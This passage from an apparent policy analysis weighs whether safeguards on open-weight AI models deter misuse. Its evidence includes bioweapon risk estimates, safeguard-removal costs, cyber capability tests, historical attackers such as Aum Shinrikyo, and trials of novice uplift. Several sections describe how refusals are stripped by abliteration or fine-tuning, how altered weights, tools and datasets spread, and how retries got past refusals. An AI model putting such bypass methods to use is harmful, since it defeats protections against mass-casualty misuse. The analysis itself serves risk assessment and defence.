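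The example also assumes that a developer could halve either kind of harm, which favors the high-resource argument. No safeguard tested on an open-weight model seems likely to stop a well-resourced team. A stronger safeguard would have to prevent a fifth of the harm from the five groups to do as much good as one that halves the low-skill misuse. A developer could accept that catastrophes account for most of the expected harm and still work on stopping novices first, because safeguards have some effect against them.

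### A probability that nobody has measured

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to a real version of this calculation. It covers lone attackers and very small groups who might start an epidemic with an engineered virus. For several types of people, Righetti estimates how many there are, what share could make a virus, what share would try in a given year and how many of those the authorities would stop. The last two steps are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

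Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

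This makes the first premise plausible but doesn't establish it, because there is no comparable total for low-skill misuse. Commey's model covers both, but in arbitrary units. Righetti's estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% a year for the higher risk.

Other surveys show how far experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

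In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that asked 77 forecasters a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, whereas a factor of 2.5 was enough to reverse the order in the invented example. Both surveys included accidents as well as attacks, so the chance of a deliberate attack that depends on an open-weight model must be lower than these figures, by an unknown amount.

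A trial whose results the same forecasters had tried to predict did little to settle the matter. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% finished all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models. The forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish. When they learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

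The trial may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI increased novices' success from 5% to 25%.

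The participants were novices, so these results don't measure how much a model would help a well-resourced team. Developers could measure part of this by having experts attack a model before release. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported doing so.

### Do dangerous people have the skill to remove safeguards?

The second premise is easily true of ordinary refusals. Removing them costs very little, and a group planning a mass-casualty attack has a much stronger motive to do so than someone who is merely curious. If the group lacks the skill, it can hire a specialist, who doesn't need to know what the model is for.

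Some people with relevant expertise ask AI models for dangerous help. Anthropic disclosed five cases that might have supported weapons development, including attempts to make a human virus more infectious and toxins more lethal. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Chinese-language report, says the users were all researchers outside the United States. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, they had hidden which countries they were in. Anthropic banned their accounts. But neither report establishes that any of them meant to hurt anyone, and an expert quoted by Zaobao says malicious and ordinary research often look alike.

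The premise is less convincing if it implies that only well-resourced people could cause a catastrophe. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills. They warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

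Righetti's estimates suggest that better AI would make this more important. The imagined AI system increases the number of people able to engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. Multiplying Righetti's central values for each type of person gives a rough idea of who would make the attempts. Without the AI system, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about half of them. With it, their share falls to about a tenth, and people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering account for about 70%. (These shares are approximate, because the rounded values don't reproduce the totals from Righetti's simulations.)

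Many of those graduates would have neither a large budget nor any skill at removing safeguards. A safeguard that stopped them would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, contrary to the argument's conclusion, as long as they couldn't download a copy with the safeguard already removed. The high-resource argument tends not to account for this difference between skill at causing harm and skill at removing safeguards.

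### Attackers who have other means

Capable states may not need the model. In War on the Rocks, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering describes a small biotechnology company that used AI tools to change which organ a harmless virus could reach, so that it could deliver treatments for brain diseases. The researcher judges that states, companies and even some university laboratories could easily do work on this scale. For a state that has its own laboratories and can train its own models, p may be close to zero however dangerous the state is.

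If so, a safeguard is the wrong tool for dealing with states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with a similar conclusion, that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but governments mostly have to deter a state programme by other means.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that open-weight releases can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors. This is compatible with the objection, because a model can save a capable group time and money without being indispensable to it. But it means the high-resource argument applies best to groups somewhat below the level of a major state. The adversary that Wallace and colleagues imagined for gpt-oss is a good example, since it could afford to retrain a model but not to build one of the same quality. Such a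 group has a lot to gain from an open-weight model, unless another of similar ability is easier to alter.

### The most that a safeguard can cost an attacker

The cost of training a comparable model from scratch limits how expensive any safeguard can be to remove, because an attacker would train a new model if that were cheaper. The limit may be even lower, since a general model learns about thousands of subjects, while an attacker may need only one and could pay for much less training.

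The commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum who estimated that the attack on filtered language models would cost about $200 makes this point using Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model that cost an estimated $10 million to train. For a team with $1 million, even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would raise the cost to only ten times its budget. Leading language models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so their developers could make safeguards more expensive to remove. But no removal cost would be high enough to stop a government that can afford to train such a model.

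The ceiling is also falling. The commentator uses two estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Computing hardware gives about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, and better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three. Together they make training about 4.2 times cheaper every year. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that is to keep out an attacker with budget B for t years must today cost at least

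R = B · gᵗ

to remove. For a $10,000 attacker and three years, R is $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, if only hardware improves. At the faster rate it is $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000, which the commentator gives as roughly $700,000. Compared with the $200 attack, removal would have to become about 140 times more expensive in the first case and 3,700 times in the second.

The same formula gives the following requirements for three years of protection against the attacker tiers used so far.

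| Attacker and budget | Removal cost needed today, hardware progress only | Removal cost needed today, combined progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, $300 | $820 | $22,000 |
| Skilled specialist, $10,000 | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| Well-resourced team, $1 million | $2.7 million | $74 million |

The last figure is more than seven times what Evo 2 cost to train. At the faster rate, a team with $1 million could therefore train its own equivalent of Evo 2 after about 19 months, whatever safeguard the original had. At the slower rate, the team would have to wait almost seven years.

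### How far to trust the calculation

The hardware rate is the more reliable of the two. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year, or a factor of 1.4. Gomes also reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. That figure doesn't apply here because it concerns the use of finished models, and training costs have not fallen nearly as fast. If they had, the outlook for safeguards would be much worse.

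The threefold gain from better methods is less certain. The commentator acknowledges that such progress tends to come in jumps, so assuming a smooth rate may be badly wrong over three years. The threefold figure is also for training new models. Someone altering an existing model is stuck with its design and can benefit from only some of the improvements.

An attacker will either remove the safeguard or train a new model, whichever is cheaper, and the two costs may fall at different speeds. Suppose the removal cost falls only as hardware improves, while the cost of training an equivalent of Evo 2 falls at the combined rate. A safeguard that costs $27,000 to remove today would cost $10,000 to remove in three years, when a new model would cost about $135,000. The $27,000 safeguard would have been enough to keep out the specialist, so the $740,000 requirement would have been much too strict.

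But attack methods also improve in jumps. For example, abliteration made fine-tuning unnecessary for removing refusals. A similar discovery about how to get around data filtering could make even the faster rate too optimistic.

Model size adds another unknown. The $200 attack was on models with about 7 billion weights. The commentator supposes that the removal cost C grows with the number of weights N as

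C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. If k is 1, so that the cost grows in proportion to size, the same attack on a model with 700 billion weights would cost $20,000. That is not far short of the $27,000 requirement, but a long way from $740,000, which would need a k of about 1.8. Nobody has published a measurement of k for any safeguard. The requirement for large models could therefore be nearly met already or still be far out of reach.

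Like the $200 estimate, these figures all leave out the cost of data and expertise, so they understate what a real attacker would spend on removal. Expertise may become cheaper, though, because AI models are getting better at the engineering involved. The $10,000 budget is also a strange choice for biological weapons. Experts quoted by Zaobao say the laboratory work takes equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone who can pay for that would probably not give up over another $10,000.

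The commentator concludes that safeguards are best seen as a way to gain time for other defences. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives an idea of what those defences could achieve. Its experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if models were also protected against being tricked, frontier models had closed weights, and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Because these measures included closed weights, the forecast doesn't show how much screening would do if the weights were open. But screening would still apply to someone using an altered model, so it is worth delaying attackers until screening is in place.

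### Organised cybercrime

Criminal hacking fits neither standard well. Organised gangs are far more numerous than groups capable of a mass-casualty attack, and many can remove refusals themselves or easily hire someone who can. Their individual crimes usually fall well short of catastrophe. To extend the invented example, suppose 2,000 gangs each have a 5% yearly chance of causing 5,000 units of harm because of the model. Their expected harm is 500,000 units, the same as that of the five groups, and a removable safeguard would prevent almost none of it.

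In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models, whose users no developer can monitor, trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks.

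Safeguards barely affected these tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times. At advertised prices, a long attempt to attack a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Anyone able to direct such an attack could afford that, so these models' safeguards would also fail the low-skill standard.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best models can complete tasks about a third to a half as long as they can. The newest closed models then improved faster than the trend, which may have widened the gap for a time.

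Tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fit this picture. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The security company Irregular got similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found that the model had reached a level that closed models first reached only months earlier, but that the best closed models were still clearly better at sustaining a long operation.

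Closed models have since advanced further. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had hardened and built without a planted attack route. The faster one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a mistake in the network's setup made the attack easier. If an open-weight model matched this result four to seven months after the report, it would do so between April and July 2027. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will keep up with the recent jumps. But it sees no sign that progress is slowing, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

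Tamper-resistant safeguards have so far addressed this problem poorly. Data filtering has worked best where developers could remove a whole scientific field, but hacking relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and programming is a main reason people want these models. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the most capable closed systems. The timing of a release is therefore at least as important as its safeguards.

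However, a safeguard against gangs might not need to last three years. With hacking ability improving this quickly, a gang would probably abandon a protected model as soon as a better one appeared, so a few months of resistance could cover most of the time when the model was worth attacking. The benefit would then depend on whether the next model's developer had protected it too.

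## What groups and individuals who sought mass-casualty weapons could do

The case for designing safeguards against capable attackers depends on the assumption that people who want to kill on a large scale are technically skilled or can get help from someone who is. Few people outside governments have tried this with chemical or biological weapons, but scholars and officials have studied several who did. Most were less capable than their reputations suggest, and an AI model could have made up for only some of their weaknesses.

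### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a government. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the group's weapons work partly from interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. They thank one former member in particular, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, so their account may depend heavily on what a few prisoners remembered or chose to tell. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

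Aum was rich and had many educated members. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), it had about $1 billion in assets and more than 300 people in its science ministry. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. Its public relations minister had a master's in artificial intelligence. Aum also owned a computer retailer, recruited inside electronics and defence companies, and sent members to steal technical documents.

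Its biological programme still failed. Seiichi Endo, who ran it, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but the programme worked with bacteria, which he had little practice in handling. From 1990 to 1993, Aum repeatedly tried to spread what it had produced, but no one inside or outside the group seems to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a dangerous strain, and he lists so many other obstacles that he calls the failure "over determined". Leitenberg (2018) agrees in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that the group lacked both a dangerous strain and competent staff. He has argued for years that governments exaggerate the threat of bioterrorism, whereas Danzig has long campaigned for stronger defences against it, so their agreement makes this explanation somewhat more credible.

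Bad management made Aum Shinrikyo's problems worse. One member nearly drowned in a tank of the product and showed no symptoms, but the leaders sprayed it anyway. According to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report that the think tank CNAS carried about its own study, senior members exaggerated their progress to please the group's leader, Shoko Asahara. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) suggests that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is unlikely to exercise sound scientific judgement.

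The need for secrecy also slowed Aum down. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was building a weapons facility on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't seriously resume biological work until 1992.

The chemical programme did much better. Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and making thousands ill. According to CNAS, Danzig's explanation is that a trained chemist can follow a familiar procedure, while growing bacteria takes practical skill that people acquire only in a laboratory. Aum still fell far short of what it wanted. It made the sarin for the Tokyo attack hastily and released it two days before a planned police raid, according to *Why Couldn’t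 the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article on the Japanese site nippon.com. A study of the group's engineering, *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, attributes the shortfall to fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

### Groups that depended on one or two specialists

Al-Qaeda was far worse than Aum at this kind of science, though far better at killing people by ordinary means. Leitenberg, drawing partly on declassified documents, reports that the group assigned its biological work to a Malaysian member with a bachelor's degree from an American college. His relevant experience was testing blood and urine samples in the army, and he achieved nothing. Al-Qaeda also paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain equipment and material, but he failed too. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists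 gave advice that apparently made no difference. The group had no usable weapon when the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001.

The Al-Abud network, a group of former Iraqi security officials and Saddam Hussein loyalists, recruited a chemist in late 2003 and later replaced him with a younger one. Sympathetic businessmen bought the supplies. According to Leitenberg, both chemists were incompetent, neither made the chemical weapons the group had asked for, and American-led investigators had broken up the network by June 2004.

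ISIS made a chemical weapon in 2015, apparently through the work of a single French member. It controlled Mosul at the time, so it had an income and could work without interference, but production was slow and the quality poor. Private organisations counted 76 alleged chemical attacks by October 2017, most of them with other chemicals. Leitenberg warns that this total may be badly inflated, and he found few reported casualties and no reported deaths.

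The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru with a commune in Oregon, succeeded with less expertise than any of these groups because they attempted something much easier. In 1984 they contaminated food in ten restaurants as a trial run for keeping voters at home during a local election. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services played a central part. Török and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 1997 that 751 people fell ill and none died. The group's methods would not have been enough to kill thousands.

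### Experts with access and a man without it

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, had done it alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence was not enough on its own to establish where the anthrax came from.

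If the official finding is right, one trained person with access to a good laboratory did more harm with a biological weapon than Aum, which had $1 billion. He already had the knowledge, the practical skill and the material. The small number of deaths is probably a poor measure of what he could have done, because he sent small quantities by post.

People who can't make a weapon themselves can also get one from an expert. Leitenberg describes a Russian chemist, Leonid Rink, who gave a vial of nerve agent to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman. The gang presumably couldn't have made the agent itself.

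Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist, had the intent but none of these advantages. His manifesto advocated biological weapons, but Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained or could have made any. In 2011 he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns.

### What held them back

The table leaves out Rink, who supplied a weapon but didn't plan an attack.

| Case | Relevant training | Money and organisation | Main limits | Result |
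|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Science graduates, including a chemist and a virologist | About $1 billion; hundreds of technical staff | Little practice with bacteria, poor management, secrecy | Biological attacks hurt no one; sarin killed about 20 |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A nurse | Large commune with its own medical services | Modest aim and simple methods | 751 ill, no deaths |
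| Al-Qaeda, until 2001 | A medical technician; outside scientists | International network | No competent specialist | No usable weapon |
| Al-Abud network, 2003–2004 | Two recruited chemists | Wealthy sympathisers | Incompetent staff; broken up within months | None of the weapons it sought |
| ISIS, 2014–2017 | Apparently one main specialist | Held a large city, with substantial income | Slow, poor-quality production | Few reported casualties, no reported deaths |
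| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A senior biodefence researcher | Acted alone; government laboratory | Small quantities | 5 dead, 17 ill |
| Breivik, until 2011 | None known | Acted alone | No known means of making a weapon | No known attempt with such weapons |

Aum and ISIS had plenty of money, but neither produced a weapon that killed thousands, so money doesn't explain the results. Practical skill explains much more, at least in biology. The government researcher was the only person in the table with real laboratory skill in the organism he used, and the only one whose biological weapon killed anybody.

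Missing knowledge also played some part, especially for al-Qaeda's technician. But Aum's failures had as much to do with how the group operated. Better instructions will not much help a group that won't check whether its product works. Aum's leaders might have learned from a model that something was wrong, but they ignored a sign of this when a member exposed to the product did not fall ill.

This matters for safeguards because a model mainly supplies knowledge and advice. It can help with troubleshooting, which would have been valuable to an isolated specialist like al-Qaeda's. It can't give someone hands-on skill or make a frightened organisation patient, but it may let a group work with fewer people, which would make secrecy easier.

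### A small sample of known cases

There are so few cases that they can be used to support almost any conclusion. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, which covers the older literature, both writers who discount the danger of such attacks and writers who fear it cite Aum. Bleek himself advises caution in generalising from so strange a group.

Only Aum and al-Qaeda clearly tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. Even if each had a 50% chance of succeeding, there would be a one in four chance that both failed, so their failures alone are weak evidence. The details of their attempts are more informative, because they suggest that neither group came close.

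There must also be attempts that nobody knows about. Health officials at first blamed the Rajneeshees' outbreak on restaurant workers, and investigators traced it to the commune only about a year later. Japanese police took samples after neighbours complained about a smell from one of Aum's buildings in 1993, but didn't test them until after the subway attack. If Aum had stopped then, its biological programme might have remained unknown.

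Unknown attempts probably mostly failed, since a successful mass killing would be hard to miss. Including them would make the typical would-be attacker look even less capable. But the sample also leaves out capable people who considered an attack and decided it was too difficult. If AI models made an attack look easier, some of these people might change their minds, and past attackers would then be a poor guide to future ones.

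In 2018, before people could ask a language model for help, Leitenberg judged that the threat from such attackers was very low. Danzig found the same history less reassuring. He compared the risk from violent cults to Russian roulette, because most prove harmless but eventually one does not. The evidence about Aum is compatible with both positions, which differ over how often a group with Aum's ambitions and better scientists will emerge.

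### Which of them could have got past a safeguard

None of these people had access to a modern language model, so any estimate of what they could have done with one is partly guesswork. Still, their staff and resources make some routes more plausible than others.

A group like Aum could probably remove refusals itself, since public tools can now do this and Aum had computer engineers. One member had a degree in artificial intelligence, but he ran public relations and had trained long before modern language models, so his degree is weaker evidence of this ability. Aum was also willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, about the budget OpenAI gave the attacker it simulated.

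A model trained on thoroughly filtered data would have been harder for Aum to misuse. Endo could presumably have found the papers needed to retrain it. But the group would also have had to notice any wrong answers the retrained model gave, and Aum's leaders missed much more obvious failures.

Al-Qaeda and the Al-Abud network would more likely have hired someone to remove a model's refusals. They had hired scientists with dismal results, but this job is easier to hire for because the employer can see within a minute whether the model still refuses. With a filtered model, an employer who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether the restored answers are correct.

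Downloading a copy that someone else had altered would have been even simpler. Bleek reports that Aum avoided legitimate culture collections because it feared investigators could trace the purchase. A group with that worry would have good reason to run a model on its own computer rather than use an online service that keeps records, and to download an altered copy rather than hire a specialist who might talk.

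Breivik could have run an altered model without any technical background. The Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters didn't need a model, so no model safeguard would have affected them.

The assumption that dangerous people are technically strong is therefore mostly wrong, but removable safeguards are still weak protection against them. Nearly everyone in the table who might have wanted a model could have got past its refusals by one of these routes, usually without much removal skill. Data filtering works better because most of the groups had too little harm skill to restore what the filtering had left out. This protection lasts only until someone competent restores it and publishes the result.

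### What attackers have done with AI models so far

Two bombings in 2025 give some idea of how violent people use AI. In January, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In June, according to federal court documents, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Both bombers died. They had used conventional explosives, and the authorities did not say that either had altered a model.

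These men behaved like casual users. In a sense, the researchers in the five cases Anthropic disclosed did too, since their knowledge of biology evidently didn't lead them to run their own model. Nobody has shown that these researchers meant any harm.

This evidence is skewed toward attackers who use hosted services, however, because the police can obtain those services' records. An altered model run at home leaves traces only on one computer, and investigators may not look for them or mention them. Extremists who are good with open-weight models would therefore be the hardest to find. The known cases show that some attackers ask a chatbot for help without taking technical precautions, but not what share do.

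### Two trials with novices

Most of these groups lacked practical skill, so what they could do with a model depends largely on whether it can supply that skill. Researchers have tested this by giving beginners a task and comparing those who have AI models with those who have only the internet. Two such studies from 2026 had very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that forecasters badly misjudged. The 153 novices each had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, and they received goals but no instructions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they roughly match the novices in developers' safety policies.

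Only four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference could easily be chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, according to the researchers. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from the AI models.

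Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The pooled analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

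Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices only on a computer. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The headline result is that those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares odds and not percentages. For a success rate p,

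odds = p / (1 − p)

A success rate of 5% gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%. This matches the study's adjusted result, in which accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. People with AI were therefore about three and a half times as likely to be right, but they were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

AI nonetheless improved novices' scores by a large margin. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices' lead over them less impressive. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

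Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which they take as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder novices. That conclusion goes somewhat too far. Another AI system inferred the figure largely from participants' written responses, a test question may not look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal, and some participants had experience in testing models. The models were mainly closed, so the result is not direct evidence about open-weight safeguards.

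### Why the two results differ

The models are an unlikely explanation. Both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. For the laboratory trial, the developers even switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Participants in the computer study only had to give a correct answer, while those in the laboratory also had to act on it, notice when something went wrong and repeat the work, often over several days. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching a procedure shows details that a written description leaves out.

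Novices were also bad at catching the models' mistakes. AI users asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but they didn't ask for the correct ones any more often. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot a wrong suggestion or ask a sharper question, while a beginner may not know that anything is missing. Participants who relied heavily on the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them less.

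One result from the computer study fits this explanation. On a virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the others (53.4% against 58.2%). AI may help novices most when the hard part is finding information. The result is uncertain, though, because some models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

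Zhang, who wrote the survey of safety policies and was not a member of that team, cautions that results from such trials depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. The same caution applies to comparing these trials with historical cases. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and objective tests of what participants produced. Participants did not have to hide their work or flatter a leader. The trial therefore removed many of the obstacles that defeated Aum, and completing its tasks would not have made anyone capable of an attack. Hong and colleagues say the results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process independently.

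### What newer models leave unsettled

A repeat of the trial might go differently, given the evidence that 2026 models give more accurate laboratory advice. Better advice would mean fewer of the wrong answers that beginners failed to catch. It would help less with manual skill, unless models also became better at watching someone work and correcting them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so novices may not have been using abilities that the models already had.

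Hong and colleagues add that specialised biology models make fewer errors and that people are getting better at using AI. They advise against treating their result as a worst case, especially for systems that connect a model to automated laboratory equipment. Automation could weaken the historical pattern more than better advice would, because it could replace some of the practical skill that past attackers lacked.

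This matters even if open-weight models lag behind the newest closed ones. If they trail by less than a year, altered copies as capable as the models in Hong and colleagues' trial have probably been available since some time in 2026. A novice with such a copy would be in much the same position as the trial's AI group, which used mid-2025 models that didn't refuse requests, but would not have the group's laboratory.

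A better test for choosing safeguards would compare novices given a filtered open-weight model with novices given an otherwise identical unfiltered one, with refusals removed from both models. If the two groups did equally well in the laboratory, filtering would be withholding knowledge that novices couldn't use anyway. Repeating the test with trained biologists would show whether filtering matters more for people who already have the practical skill.

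## How sharing a broken safeguard changes the answer

Real attackers can share a model after removing its safeguard, while a laboratory trial can prevent participants from doing so. Once a specialist publishes the modified model, a casual user who downloads it has the same model as the specialist, so skill at removing safeguards no longer separates the four attacker tiers.

Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft described this problem for music, films and software in the early 2000s, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assumed that some users, possibly experts, would defeat any copy protection, and that others would copy the result if they could and wanted to. They called a protection system weak if it was open to "break once, break everywhere", meaning that whatever an attacker learned from one copy worked on all the others. Every download of an open-weight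 model contains the same weights, so any safeguard in them has this weakness.

### What people can share

How much a recipient gains depends on what the other person shares.

| What someone shares | What the recipient needs | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | A computer that can run the model | Any ability the alteration didn't restore |
| A method, as instructions or a tool | The original model, some computing power and, without a tool, removal skill | Knowledge the model never learned |
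| A dataset for fine-tuning | The original model, computing power and some removal skill | A way to check that the retrained model is right |
| A hosted service | An account and sometimes a small payment | Privacy, and access if the operator closes it |

For someone who wants to run a model privately, altered weights take the least work to use. A second person often compresses the model for home computers by storing each weight less precisely. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed versions on Hugging Face, an average of 2.4 for every original uncensored model. Compression doesn't bring the refusals back. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that compressed models answered 68% of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they were made from. The user can then install the compressed model with a single command in Ollama, a program for running models at home.

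A shared method takes more work to use than a shared model, but people can apply it to models that don't exist yet. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 548 models that people had made by abliteration. The makers of 180 of these models named the script they had used, and they named only six different scripts. According to 10a Labs, the public tool that automated the removal of refusals accounted for no models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November. By early March 2026, the number of people who had published an uncensored model had grown from about 640 to at least 1,055.

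Sharing a dataset matters most when the safeguard is data filtering, because an attacker needs good material to teach the model the missing subject. People already reuse datasets to make uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 719 such datasets, each used for about five models on average. Choosing papers to restore a model's knowledge of a filtered scientific field takes expertise in that field, but it only has to be done once. If a biologist published a well-sorted collection, a hobbyist could fine-tune a model on it without being able to judge the papers.

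A hosted service requires the least from its users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. The operator also supplies the hardware, so a service could give casual users access to models too large to run themselves. But the operator may keep records, which would deter a secretive group.

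### What does not transfer

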